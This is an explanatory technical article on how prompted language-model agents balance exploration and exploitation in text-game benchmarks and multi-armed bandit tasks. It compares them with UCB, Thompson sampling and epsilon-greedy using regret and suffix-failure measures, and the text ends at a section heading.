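# Exploration and exploitation in language-model agents that play text games, and how prompted exploration compares with bandit algorithms

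## Text games, language-model agents and the choice to explore

A text game is a computer program that describes a place in words and waits for the player to type what to do next. The genre became popular in the early 1980s with adventures such as *Zork*. Researchers now use these games to test language models because a model can play them just by reading and writing text.

Suppose one such game takes place in a kitchen. The recipe calls for a fried potato, a fried carrot and a pepper, but the player can't see a pepper. The player has just typed "cook potato in stove" and earned a point. The carrot is on the counter, so "cook carrot in stove" will very probably earn another. The player could instead type "open fridge", which earns nothing by itself. The fridge may be empty, but it could contain the pepper, which the player needs to finish the meal.

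Cooking the carrot is *exploitation*, which means choosing the action that looks best given what the player already knows. Opening the fridge is *exploration*, which means choosing an action for what it may reveal, even if it may bring less immediate reward. With unlimited turns, the order would hardly matter. When turns are limited, opening doors leaves fewer turns for cooking, but a player who only repeats what has worked never finds the pepper.

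### The turn cycle

The player is an *agent*, a language model that repeatedly reads the game's text and writes a command. Each turn begins when the game prints an *observation*, such as the description of the kitchen. A small program adds this text to the model's prompt, below the observations and commands from earlier turns. The model then writes a command a few words long. The game's parser, which interprets typed text, either matches the command to an event in the game world or rejects it with an error message. The game updates its record of the world, adds any points to the score and prints the next observation.

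In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) present DORA, a method in which the model lists possible commands and a separate rule picks one. They write the history before turn $t$ as $h_t = \{(o_i, a_i, r_i)\}_{i=1}^{t-1}$, the list of past observations, commands and rewards. The agent is a probability distribution over commands, $\pi(a \mid h_t, \tau; \theta)$, which also depends on the current observation $o_t$. The symbol $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of each next token (a word or piece of a word) is.

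The agent sees only what the game prints, which is mostly the current room and what the player is carrying, and not the game's full record of the world. Researchers call this *partial observability*. In *TextWorld*, Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018) give the example of a room with a locked blue chest. The room's description is the same whether or not the player picked up a blue key earlier, so the right command depends on information missing from the latest observation. A game may also answer both "take blue key" and "take red apple" with just "taken". An agent that reacts only to the newest text will go wrong in such cases.

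A language-model agent remembers events in a game only if they are in its prompt, because playing doesn't change its weights. If it finds the fridge empty and that line is later cut from the history, it no longer knows the fridge is empty. Reinforcement learning, the older approach to these games, updates a network's weights from experience and needs a lot of it. In *ScienceWorld*, Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) trained agents this way on eight parallel copies of the game, for 100,000 steps per copy. The language-model agents that Gurjar and colleagues tested get 100 turns.

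A model may not use a fact that is in its prompt. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in an earlier kind of agent, trained on expert demonstrations and given a memory of recent observations. When a command failed, the game's reply contained no useful information, and an agent that always wrote its most probable command tended to repeat it at the same observation, which is called a *loop*. To address this, the researchers had the agent generate alternative commands after a failure and use its most probable command otherwise, which is a crude rule for when to explore.

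### The TALES suite

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, gathered five existing text-game environments into one benchmark of 122 tasks. Gurjar and colleagues use all five for their game experiments, with the same cap of 100 turns per episode, and report each score as a percentage of the points available in the task. The environments differ in ways that change what exploration costs and what it can find:

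| Environment | Tasks | Average length of a known solution, in turns | Explains why a command failed | Gives points along the way | Accepts similar wordings | Can become unwinnable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld | 10 | 14 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| TextWorldExpress | 16 | 33 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AlfWorld | 12 | 6 | no | no | no | no |
| ScienceWorld | 30 | 42 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
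| Jericho | 54 | 87 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The TextWorld tasks are cooking games much like the kitchen above. The agent has to find a recipe's ingredients and prepare them as instructed, and it earns a point for each sub-goal. The games range in difficulty from one room and one ingredient to twelve rooms and three ingredients.

*TextWorldExpress* (Jansen and Côté, 2022) is a much faster rewrite of such games. Its parser is stricter, so a slightly reworded command fails. TALES includes 16 of its tasks. In one, the agent searches rooms for a coin, which is close to pure exploration. Others involve cooking, sorting, arithmetic or putting household objects back where they belong. Nine are versions of Simon Says, where the agent has to repeat the commands that the game lists and a single wrong one sends it back to the start. Those nine offer almost nothing to discover, and an exploratory command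 usually just loses progress. An average over the TextWorldExpress tasks is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent explores.

AlfWorld has six types of household chores: putting an object somewhere, examining it under a lamp, cleaning it, heating it or cooling it before putting it away, and putting away two objects of the same kind. A typical goal is to put a pillow in an armchair. The object may be in any of several closed drawers or cabinets, and the agent can carry only one thing at a time. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) lists ten command forms for this environment, including "go to", "open", "take" and "heat". Sparse feedback makes the tasks harder, since every failed command gets the same reply, "Nothing happens", whether the agent misnamed an object or tried something impossible, and the only reward is a single point at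 the end. No command can ruin the task, though, so a bad guess only wastes a turn. Because there are only 12 tasks, solving one more raises an agent's average by over eight percentage points.

In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out elementary-school science experiments in a world of ten connected locations. In one task it must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity, then put the fork in a blue box if it does and a green box if it does not. The agent can test the fork by wiring it into a circuit with a battery and a bulb and seeing whether the bulb lights up. Wang and colleagues gave each task between 2 and 15 optional sub-goals that earn part of the score. Many tasks have more than one solution. For example, the agent can heat something in the kitchen oven or in the workshop's blast furnace. Some mistakes make a task impossible to finish, but the agent can reset the game with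 a command.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the agent's uncertainty in both AlfWorld and ScienceWorld as uncertainty about where objects are, and finds fewer possible locations for them in ScienceWorld. That seems right for ScienceWorld tasks such as melting a known metal. It fits less well when the agent has to find the conductivity or melting point of an unknown substance, because the experiment is then itself a form of exploration.

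Unlike the others, Jericho uses games that people wrote to entertain other people. Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues presented this software interface in *Interactive Fiction Games* (2019), and it covers *Zork*, the horror story *Anchorhead* and dozens of others. The player often has to work out the goal while playing, and points mark progress through the story. Some of the games take 17 turns and others more than 500. Cui and colleagues calculated that a player who follows a known solution for 100 turns collects 58% of the points on average, but only 11% in *Anchorhead*. The cap on turns therefore limits Jericho scores, however well the agent explores.

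### Prompting styles

Researchers keep the games the same across experiments and vary the instructions to the model. Gurjar and colleagues compare DORA with four established prompt styles, and in their results each name refers to the specific prompt wording they used.

*Zero-shot* prompting gives the model no worked examples and does not ask for reasoning. The prompt states that the goal is the highest final score, requests one short command and suggests typing "help" when stuck. *Chain-of-thought* prompting asks the model to reason first about what the scene contains, what the immediate sub-goal is and which command best serves it, then write the command on a separate line. *ReAct* prompting asks for one line of thought followed by one line with the command. In Gurjar and colleagues' wording, the chain-of-thought and ReAct prompts differ mainly in how much structure the reasoning has.

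With *tree-of-thought* prompting, the model looks only one step ahead. It must write exactly three candidate commands that differ in substance, predict the outcome of each, and rate each from 1 to 5 for progress and again for safety. The candidate with the highest total becomes the command. The progress rating counts "unlock new options", but the safety rating penalizes commands that might lead to a dead end, and neither rating gives credit for answering an open question about the game.

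None of the four prompts includes an explicit instruction to explore, beyond the advice to try "help". Any exploring the agent does under them comes from the model's default behavior. For this reason, Gurjar and colleagues add a fifth baseline, Prompt Explore, which adds an instruction to the zero-shot prompt to choose a more exploratory command when uncertain or stuck in a loop.

### The bandit as a game with one situation

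An agent may fail at a text game because it explored too little, misread the room or forgot the recipe. To study the choice between exploring and exploiting by itself, researchers use a *bandit*, a repeated choice among fixed options, or "arms", with unknown average rewards, where the chooser sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Gurjar and colleagues, who call the problem a "unit test" for exploration strategies, give the model five coloured buttons and up to 500 presses. Before each press, the prompt lists how often the agent has pressed each button and the average reward it received. The agent exploits when it presses the button with the best average and explores when it presses one it has rarely tried. Statisticians and computer scientists have good algorithms for this problem, including UCB, Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy, and precise measures of how well they perform.

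A bandit is a severe simplification of a game because nothing the agent does changes the situation. The blue button gives the same average reward on the last press as on the first, so the agent only needs to remember each button's count and average. In a game, the value of a command depends on where the agent is and what it has already done. For example, "cook carrot in stove" is useful only once.

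Exploring a bandit means collecting more samples of a few known options, whereas exploring a text game mostly means reaching new places and trying new commands. Bandit rewards are random, so an agent has to try each option many times to learn its value. Most text games are deterministic, although Hausknecht and colleagues note exceptions, including *Zork*. When the same command in the same state always has the same result, an agent learns nothing by repeating it, such as by looking in the fridge a second time. An agent could therefore be good at one kind of exploration and bad at the other.

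A bandit also has no irreversible moves. Pressing a bad button loses a little expected reward on that round, and the same buttons are available on the next. In Jansen and Côté's cooking games, an agent that slices a carrot when the recipe says to chop it has failed the task. *Zork* has a trapdoor that locks behind the player. Exploration can do lasting damage in such games, and the agent may not know beforehand which commands are risky.

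Rewards also come later in text games than in bandit problems, where each button press immediately brings a reward or nothing. Côté and colleagues estimate that most text games give a single positive reward every 10 to 20 steps, even to a player on the best possible path. Throwing a switch may have no visible effect and still be essential for finishing the game, so the agent often cannot tell whether an exploratory command was useful. Observers have the same difficulty. Cui and colleagues built automatic detectors for commands that the agent keeps repeating after they fail, and for references to objects that are not there. They found no clean way to separate wasted turns from real exploration, since the two can look identical in the transcript.

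Finally, the bandit removes what is probably the hardest part of the game, which is coming up with commands. The bandit prompt lists all five buttons, but a text game gives the agent no list of commands. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a modest vocabulary of 700 words allows $700^4$, or about 240 billion, four-word commands. Perhaps 100 million of these are grammatical and can be processed by the parser, and of those perhaps a hundred would change anything at a given moment.

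Many researchers have the game supply the valid commands at each turn, which makes it much more like a bandit problem. When Cui and colleagues added such a list to the prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, its TextWorld score rose from 18% to 39%. Their benchmark, TALES, leaves the list out, so an agent has to think of its options before it can choose among them. Bandit algorithms have no step for coming up with options. UCB, for example, starts by trying every arm once, and no agent could finish doing that in 100 turns in a game with an unlisted command set.

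## UCB, Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and the measures used to score them

Studies of language models use bandit algorithms as the standard for good exploration, although these algorithms cannot play a text game by themselves. Each is a rule simple enough to work through by hand.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces the bandit problem to Thompson, who was writing about clinical trials. A doctor with two untested drugs wants to find the better one, but finding out means giving some patients the worse drug. The name "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine.

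### The hard five-arm bandit

In a *Bernoulli bandit*, each pull of an arm gives a reward of 0 or 1. Arm $a$ gives 1 with a fixed probability $\mu_a$, which is also its mean reward. The agent doesn't know $\mu_a$. There are $K$ arms and $T$ rounds.

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, introduced a test case called the hard instance, which several later studies reuse. It has five arms, one with a mean reward of 0.6 and four with a mean reward of 0.4. Their easy instance has four arms and mean rewards of 0.75 and 0.25.

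The difficulty depends mainly on the *gap*, written $\Delta$, which is the best arm's mean minus another arm's mean. According to the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an agent needs on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ pulls of an arm to tell whether it is good or bad. For the easy bandit, with a gap of 0.5, $1/\Delta^2$ is 4. For the hard bandit, with a gap of 0.2, it is 25. An agent with 100 rounds and five arms has an average of only 20 pulls per arm, so it has to choose which arms to pull more often.

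### One decision under four rules

Suppose an agent has played 42 rounds. Arm A has given a reward in 6 of 10 pulls, arm B in 1 of 2, and each of the other three arms in 2 of 10. A has the best average, at 0.6, but B has been pulled so few times that it could easily be the better arm.

The *greedy* rule tries each arm once and from then on always picks the arm with the highest average so far. Writing $\hat\mu_a$ for arm $a$'s average reward, it picks

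$$a_t = \arg\max_a \hat\mu_a .$$

Here the greedy rule picks A. It does not account for the number of pulls behind each average, so it will return to B only if A's average falls to 0.5 or below.

*Epsilon-greedy* picks an arm at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the greedy arm. Gurjar and colleagues start $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and multiply it by 0.99 after every round. In this example, the rule can pick B only through a random choice among all five arms, so the probability of picking B is $0.1/5 = 0.02$ at the start and about 0.013 after 42 rounds of decay. The three arms with poor records are each as likely as B to be picked this way, so most of the exploration is wasted.

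*UCB*, short for upper confidence bound, gives each arm a score called an index. The index is the arm's average plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent pulls the arm more often. In the textbook version, UCB1, which comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, the agent tries each arm once and then picks

$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( \hat\mu_a + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}} \right),$$

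where $n_a$ is the number of times it has pulled arm $a$ and $t$ is the number of rounds so far. The bonus comes from a bound on how far an average of $n_a$ samples is likely to stray from the true mean. The index is therefore an optimistic guess that the data don't rule out. An arm can earn a high index by paying well or by being little tested.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues and Gurjar and colleagues both run a simpler version, with the index $\hat\mu_a + \sqrt{1/n_a}$. For the two arms in the example,

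$$\text{A: } 0.6 + \sqrt{1/10} = 0.916, \qquad \text{B: } 0.5 + \sqrt{1/2} = 1.207,$$

so the agent picks B. If B then pays 0, its index drops to 0.911 and the agent goes back to A. If B pays 1, its index rises to 1.244 and the agent picks it again. The textbook bonus also favors B, by 2.43 to 1.46, but its bonuses are much larger than the averages themselves. It would keep testing weak arms for longer.

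*Thompson sampling* keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean reward. Every arm starts with a Beta(1,1) distribution, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each reward of 1 adds one to the first parameter of that arm's distribution, and each reward of 0 adds one to the second. In each round the agent draws one random number from every arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw.

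Arm A, with 6 successes and 4 failures, now has the distribution Beta(7,5). Arm B has Beta(2,2). A's distribution has the higher mean, 0.58 against 0.50, but B's is much wider, with a standard deviation of 0.22 against 0.14. B's draw exceeds A's with probability 5/13, or about 38%, which is also the probability that B is the better arm, given the data and the starting distributions. As evidence accumulates, the distributions narrow and the agent explores less, with no need for a preset schedule.

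### Reward, regret and best-arm fraction

The simplest score for an agent is its average reward per round. On the hard five-arm bandit, the expected score is 0.6 for an agent that always picks the best arm and 0.4 for one that never does.

*Regret* is the expected reward that an agent loses, over all rounds, by not always choosing the best arm. With $\mu^*$ for the best arm's mean, the regret after $T$ rounds is

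$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left[\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right].$$

The regret sum uses the true means of the chosen arms instead of the rewards the agent received, so a lucky streak on a bad arm does not reduce regret. The *best-arm fraction*, $f$, is the share of rounds in which the agent chose the best arm.

On the hard five-arm bandit these three measures are one quantity in three forms. Auer and colleagues note that regret equals each bad arm's gap times the expected number of times the agent pulls it, added up over the bad arms. All four bad arms here have a gap of 0.2, so it makes no difference which of them the agent pulls. If $f$ is the average over many runs, the agent spends $T(1-f)$ rounds on bad arms, and

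$$R_T = 0.2 \times T \times (1-f), \qquad \text{expected average reward} = 0.4 + 0.2f .$$

An agent that beats another on reward, regret and best-arm fraction has therefore won once, not three times. The results that Gurjar and colleagues report for the four rules, averaged over 1,000 runs of 500 rounds, fit these formulas closely:

| Rule | Average reward | Best-arm fraction | Regret | Runs with a suffix failure |
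|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, simple bonus | 0.564 | 0.824 | 17.6 | 1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 0.548 | 0.743 | 25.7 | 0.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy, decaying | 0.509 | 0.550 | 45.0 | 23.0% |
| Greedy | 0.503 | 0.515 | 48.5 | 46.5% |

UCB's regret, for example, is $0.2 \times 500 \times (1 - 0.824) = 17.6$. Pressing buttons at random would give a regret of 80, and never pressing the best one would give 100.

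The three measures are no longer equivalent on other bandits. Gurjar and colleagues also use one with nine arms and mean rewards from 0.10 to 0.60, where a wrong choice adds between 0.1 and 0.5 of regret. Two agents with the same best-arm fraction can then have quite different regret. Language models also sometimes give an answer that names no valid button, which Gurjar and colleagues score as zero reward and 0.2 of regret. Such an answer adds as much regret as a bad arm but earns less reward on average, because a bad arm still gives a reward 40% of the time.

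Observed reward is also the noisiest of the three measures. In a single run of 100 rounds, luck typically moves the average reward by about 0.05, a quarter of the distance between the worst and best possible agents. Because language-model calls are expensive and slow, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran most prompts only 10 or 20 times, for 100 rounds each, and concluded that they could not use rewards to tell good methods from bad ones at that scale. They also rescaled reward so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1. By the formula above, the rescaled reward is a noisy estimate of the best-arm fraction.

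### How fast regret grows

Theorists mostly study how regret grows with the number of rounds, $T$. If it grows in proportion to $T$, which is called *linear* regret, the agent keeps losing about the same amount per round. If it grows more slowly, the average loss per round shrinks toward zero. In *EVOLVE*, a study of ways to teach bandit algorithms to language models, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) expect any good agent to achieve this slower growth.

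Greedy has linear regret because there is a fixed probability that it permanently stops choosing the best arm. This happens if the best arm gives a reward of 0 on its first pull and at least one other arm gives 1. The best arm's average then stays at 0, while the average of any arm that has given a 1 stays above 0, so greedy never returns to the best arm. On the hard five-arm bandit, the probability of this is $0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4)$, or about 35%. Greedy can also abandon the best arm later, even if that arm's first pull gives 1.

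*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies the greedy algorithm on two arms after $N$ initial pulls of each. It proves that when the gap between the arms' mean rewards is small compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$, the probability that greedy never picks the better arm again is at least a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$. Quadrupling the initial pulls therefore only halves this lower bound. Greedy corrects an overestimate of a bad arm because it keeps pulling that arm, but when it underrates a good arm, it stops pulling it and never gets the data that would change the estimate.

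*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models a series of decision-makers who each control a few consecutive rounds, see the whole history and care only about their own rewards. Each has some reason to explore early in their turn, but regret still grows linearly if each controls a fixed number of rounds, however large, and every pull carries a small penalty.

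Greedy succeeds on some bandits, including certain ones where pulling one arm gives information about others. In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) worked out exactly when greedy succeeds for any finite reward structure that the algorithm knows in advance. Pressing one of the five buttons reveals nothing about the others, but commands in a text game are often related, since finding a recipe changes what a player should expect from many other commands. The case against greedy play is therefore less clear in text games.

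The regret of epsilon-greedy depends on how $\varepsilon$ changes over time. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1, the agent loses 0.016 per round on random pulls of bad arms, even after it has identified the best one, so its regret grows linearly. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that if $\varepsilon$ shrinks roughly like $t^{-1/3}$, regret grows at most like $t^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Auer and colleagues proved that regret grows only logarithmically if $\varepsilon$ shrinks like $1/t$, but setting that schedule requires a lower bound on the gap. In their experiments on seven bandits, a well-tuned version beat the UCB variants on most of them. It did worse on one with a single good arm and nine equally bad ones, which resembles the hard five-arm bandit. Poor tuning hurt it badly on all but one of the seven.

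Gurjar and colleagues' schedule reduces epsilon much faster than any of these. It multiplies epsilon by 0.99 each round, so the agent can expect only $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$ random rounds in total, two of them on the best arm, however long it plays. An agent that stops choosing the best arm may never return to it, so regret is linear. This version of epsilon-greedy is a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence of how a method compares with epsilon-greedy in general.

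UCB1 avoids permanent mistakes because of the $\ln t$ in its bonus. While the agent ignores an arm, $n_a$ stays the same and $t$ rises, so the arm's index creeps up until the agent tries it again. The logarithm grows slowly enough that bad arms get few of these extra tries. Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 is at most

$$8\sum_{a:\,\mu_a<\mu^*}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_a} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_a \Delta_a .$$

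Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, under mild conditions, no rule can make regret grow more slowly than logarithmically in the long run.

At the run lengths feasible in language-model studies, simulations are a much better guide to regret than these theorems. For the hard five-arm bandit over 500 rounds, the UCB1 bound is about 998, although no agent's regret can exceed 100. The maximum possible regret grows with the number of rounds, and the bound drops below it only after about 7,100 rounds. Lai and Robbins's formula for the lowest possible long-run regret gives about 61 at 500 rounds, more than twice Thompson sampling's actual regret.

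The simple bonus, $\sqrt{1/n_a}$, has no $\ln t$ and loses the guarantee. If the best arm gives no reward in its first four pulls, its index is $0 + \sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$ and stays there until the agent pulls it again. A bad arm that averages 0.4 has an index above 0.5 until its hundredth pull, so the agent can spend about 400 rounds on the four bad arms. If the best arm's index ever falls below the bad arms' long-run averages, the agent may never return to it. Banihashem and colleagues proved in 2023 that bonuses of this kind, with the index capped at 1, cannot give sublinear regret.

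Krishnamurthy et al. and Gurjar et al. both present UCB as an algorithm with theoretical guarantees, but those guarantees apply to the logarithmic version, and both studies ran a simpler one without the logarithm. This probably matters little in practice, since the simple version had the lowest regret of the four rules over 500 rounds because it explores less and rarely gets stuck. Nie et al. keep the logarithm and use a bonus of $\alpha\sqrt{\log t/n_a}$ with an adjustable $\alpha$, so the UCB baseline differs between studies.

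According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues' summary of the theory, Thompson sampling in the form these studies use has regret at most on the order of $\sqrt{KT\log T}$ on any bandit, and on the order of $(K/\Delta)\log T$ on bandits like the hard one. Of the four rules as Gurjar and colleagues ran them, it is the only one whose regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than $T$.

### Suffix failures and near-uniform play

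An average over runs can hide how an agent fails. Greedy has a best-arm fraction of 0.515 because it locks onto the best arm in roughly half the runs and onto a bad arm in the rest, not because it picks the best arm about half the time in a typical run.

To detect this, Krishnamurthy and colleagues count *suffix failures*, runs in which the agent never chooses the best arm after a given round. The *suffix failure frequency* is the share of runs where this happens, usually measured from the halfway point. It works in short experiments because an agent that never pulls the best arm gets no new evidence that the arm is good, so more rounds are unlikely to fix the problem. At 100 rounds on the hard five-arm bandit, the frequency was 48% for greedy, 2% for UCB and 1% for Thompson sampling.

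It also makes the weakness of the decaying epsilon-greedy rule easy to see. Halfway through a 500-round run, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.008. The agent can expect to pick the best arm by chance only 0.15 times in the second half, so a run that is stuck on a worse arm by then will usually stay stuck.

A suffix failure frequency of zero is not proof of good exploration. An agent that presses buttons at random for 100 rounds would miss the best arm throughout the second half only about once in 70,000 runs, although it learns nothing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore add a *minimum-fraction* statistic. They take the share of rounds that went to the least-chosen arm, average it over runs, and multiply by the number of arms:

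$$K \cdot \text{MinFrac}(t) = K \cdot \text{mean over runs of } \min_a f_a(t),$$

where $f_a(t)$ is the share of the first $t$ rounds in which the agent chose arm $a$. The result is 1 if the agent chose all arms equally often and close to 0 if it nearly abandoned at least one.

Greedy scored 0.05 at 100 rounds, the score of an agent that pulls some arm only once. UCB scored 0.18 and Thompson sampling 0.28. Their scores were lower in the 200-round experiments, at 0.12 and 0.23, as expected of algorithms that pull bad arms less often over time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues diagnose near-uniform play when an agent's score stays well above those of the standard algorithms and doesn't fall over time. They use no fixed cut-off for this failure.

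They also report how often an agent picks the arm with the highest average so far. At 100 rounds, UCB did so 76% of the time and Thompson sampling 62%, so even good explorers make the greedy choice in most rounds. The language models they tested showed both suffix failures and near-uniform play, depending on the prompt.

### Naming the best arm at the end

The best-arm fraction is easy to confuse with *best-arm identification*, a task in which the agent tests the arms for a set number of rounds and is scored only on which arm it then names as best. An agent that pulls all five arms equally often has a best-arm fraction of 0.2, but it may be very good at naming the best arm afterwards.

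A rule with low regret is not necessarily the best choice for recommending an arm after testing. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the lower an algorithm's guaranteed regret during testing, the higher the minimum error it can achieve in its final recommendation. The error is the difference between the mean rewards of the best arm and the recommended arm. This is because an algorithm with low regret pulls the bad arms only a few times, and the agent needs those pulls to be sure that they are bad.

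UCB's results on the hard five-arm bandit show roughly how large this effect is. Over 500 rounds, UCB pulled the best arm about 412 times on average, leaving about 22 pulls for each bad arm. Equal testing would give every arm 100. If we treat the pulls as independent samples, the estimated difference between the best arm and a given bad arm has a standard error of 0.107 under UCB and 0.069 under equal testing. The true difference of 0.2 is then 1.9 standard errors under UCB and 2.9 under equal testing. The independence assumption is only roughly right for UCB, because its choices depend on earlier rewards.

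The longer the test, the larger the gap between what can be proved for equal testing and for Successive Elimination, a low-regret algorithm that drops arms once they look clearly worse. An exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* shows that if an agent alternates between the arms and then picks the one with the best average, its expected error eventually shrinks almost exponentially with the number of rounds. The corresponding exercise for Successive Elimination proves only that the error shrinks as a power of the number of rounds. Equal testing has a regret of 80 over 500 rounds, compared with 17.6 for UCB, but this matters only if the rewards during testing count.

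## How language models explore when they are only prompted

UCB and Thompson sampling have formulas that make them explore, but a prompted language model does not, so any exploration has to come from its training and the wording of the prompt.

### Thirty-two prompts for one bandit

In 2024 Krishnamurthy and colleagues carried out the founding experiment on whether existing models explore without extra training. Their basic prompt describes a set of buttons, lists every earlier press with its reward, and asks for the next button and nothing else. They varied it in five ways:

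- **Scenario:** the agent presses buttons, or it picks advertisements to show to users.
- **Framing:** the prompt is neutral, or it hints that the agent needs to balance exploration and exploitation.
- **History:** the prompt lists every round, or it gives only the number of presses and the average reward for each arm.
- **Answer:** the model names one arm, or it gives a probability for each arm and a program makes the draw.
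- **Reasoning:** the model only answers, or it reasons first in a chain of thought.

Five two-way choices make $2^5 = 32$ prompts. The advertising scenario might lead the model to use what it learned in training about bandit algorithms, since companies use them to choose advertisements. With a summary, the model doesn't have to do the arithmetic. Asking for probabilities could help a model that can work out how much to randomize but can't produce random choices itself.

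GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the instruction appeared only in the system message, so the researchers also tested it with *reinforced* chain-of-thought, which repeats the instruction at the end of the prompt.

The main experiments ran for 100 rounds, mostly on the hard five-arm bandit. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs under each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature. GPT-4 cost about ten times as much, so it played 10 runs under each of 10 combinations. Llama 2, a small open model, played 10 runs under each of 32. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. Most of GPT-4's results were poor too:

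| Prompt given to GPT-4 | Runs with a suffix failure | Minimum-fraction score | Rounds spent on the arm with the best average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| Basic + hint to explore | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| Basic + chain-of-thought | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| Basic + probabilities as the answer | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| Hint + summary + chain-of-thought | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
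| Hint + summary + reinforced chain-of-thought | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |
| *Thompson sampling, for comparison* | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |

The hint, the summary and the reasoning did not help when added alone. Under most prompts, GPT-4 either found the best arm early in a run and stayed with it, or hardly ever chose it. Even when the researchers extended runs with the basic prompt to 500 rounds, GPT-4 hardly ever chose the best arm in over 60% of the 20 runs.

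Asking for probabilities cured the suffix failures but produced near-uniform play, which persisted in a longer test of 200 rounds.

GPT-4 avoided both failures in one configuration, which combined the hint, the summary and reinforced chain-of-thought. Ten runs are too few to establish that, so the researchers repeated the test with 40 runs of 200 rounds, and one run (3%) had a suffix failure. When they replaced the summary with the raw list of rounds, 12% of runs failed. Krishnamurthy and colleagues drew a pessimistic conclusion from this contrast, because someone has to write the summary, and in a more complex environment it may not be clear what it should contain.

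The contrast is weak evidence because it rests on few failures: one run with the successful prompt and five with the raw-history prompt. If both prompts had the same true failure rate, a gap at least this wide would occur about 20% of the time. The raw-history prompt also had the higher median reward, at 0.65 against 0.54 on the rescaled range from 0 to 1, because it wasted fewer presses on bad arms and a few disastrous runs have little effect on a median. So the successful prompt gave some protection against getting stuck but earned less in a typical run. The evidence that GPT-4 fails under most simple prompts is much stronger than the evidence about which part of the successful prompt fixes the problem.

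The failures also depend on how noisy the rewards are. On the easy bandit, with a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 prompts avoided suffix failures even though they played almost greedily. With a gap that large, the arm that looks best after a few tries is usually the best one.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues examined single decisions to see whether the models were too greedy or too uniform. They gave GPT-3.5 histories of 30 rounds and recorded its next choice. The answer depended heavily on how those 30 rounds had been played. Even UCB picked the least-tried arm 46% of the time after random play and 9% of the time after its own play. A single choice therefore reveals little about an agent's strategy unless the experimenter controls the history.

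### Greediness, frequency bias and the knowing-doing gap

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) controlled the history in one experiment. They studied Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and identified three separate failures.

*Greediness* is the most widespread failure. The researchers measured the share of arms that the agent had tried at least once, averaged over 64 bandits of 50 rounds each. With ten arms and chain-of-thought, the 2B model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger models tried 65%. Without chain-of-thought, all three tried only about 25%. The share stopped growing after roughly ten rounds because the models went back to the best arm they had found. With twenty arms, even the largest models tried only 45%.

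This failure is more basic than most of those on the hard five-arm bandit, where an agent may drop the best arm after an unlucky start. These agents often never tried the best arm. But leaving arms untried is not always a mistake. With twenty arms, the 9B and 27B models finished with lower regret than UCB, which uses 20 of its 50 rounds to try each arm once. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the short run. Short runs are normal in text games, so coverage matters less there than which commands the agent tries.

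*Frequency bias* is a tendency to repeat the action that appears most often in the prompt, even if its reward is low. To isolate it, the researchers generated histories by random play and then repeated the last action up to 100 times. The 2B model chose the most frequent action as much as 96% of the time, and its certainty increased with the number of repetitions. The 27B model chose it only 14% of the time, but most of its other choices were greedy.

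The *knowing-doing gap* is a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its action. The researchers asked the 27B model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. They counted a rationale as correct if it gave the highest score to the same arm as the real algorithm, and 87% were correct. But the model often ignored its calculation. The paper's introduction reports that it took the greedy action in 64% of the cases with a correct rationale. The detailed analysis reports that it took the greedy action in 58% of these cases and the action UCB recommends in 21%.

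In this test, "greedy" had the unusual meaning of choosing the arm with the highest UCB score among those already tried. Such a choice can differ from UCB's recommendation only when UCB recommends an untried arm. The gap is therefore mostly a reluctance to try new arms, even just after the model has worked out that a new arm is the right choice.

In another experiment that fits this reading, a program tried every arm once before handing over to the model, and the 27B model's regret came close to UCB's. The model could choose well among arms it had seen, but it needed outside help to look at all of them. Reinforcement learning on bandit problems also made the smaller models try more arms.

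### Names that create expectations

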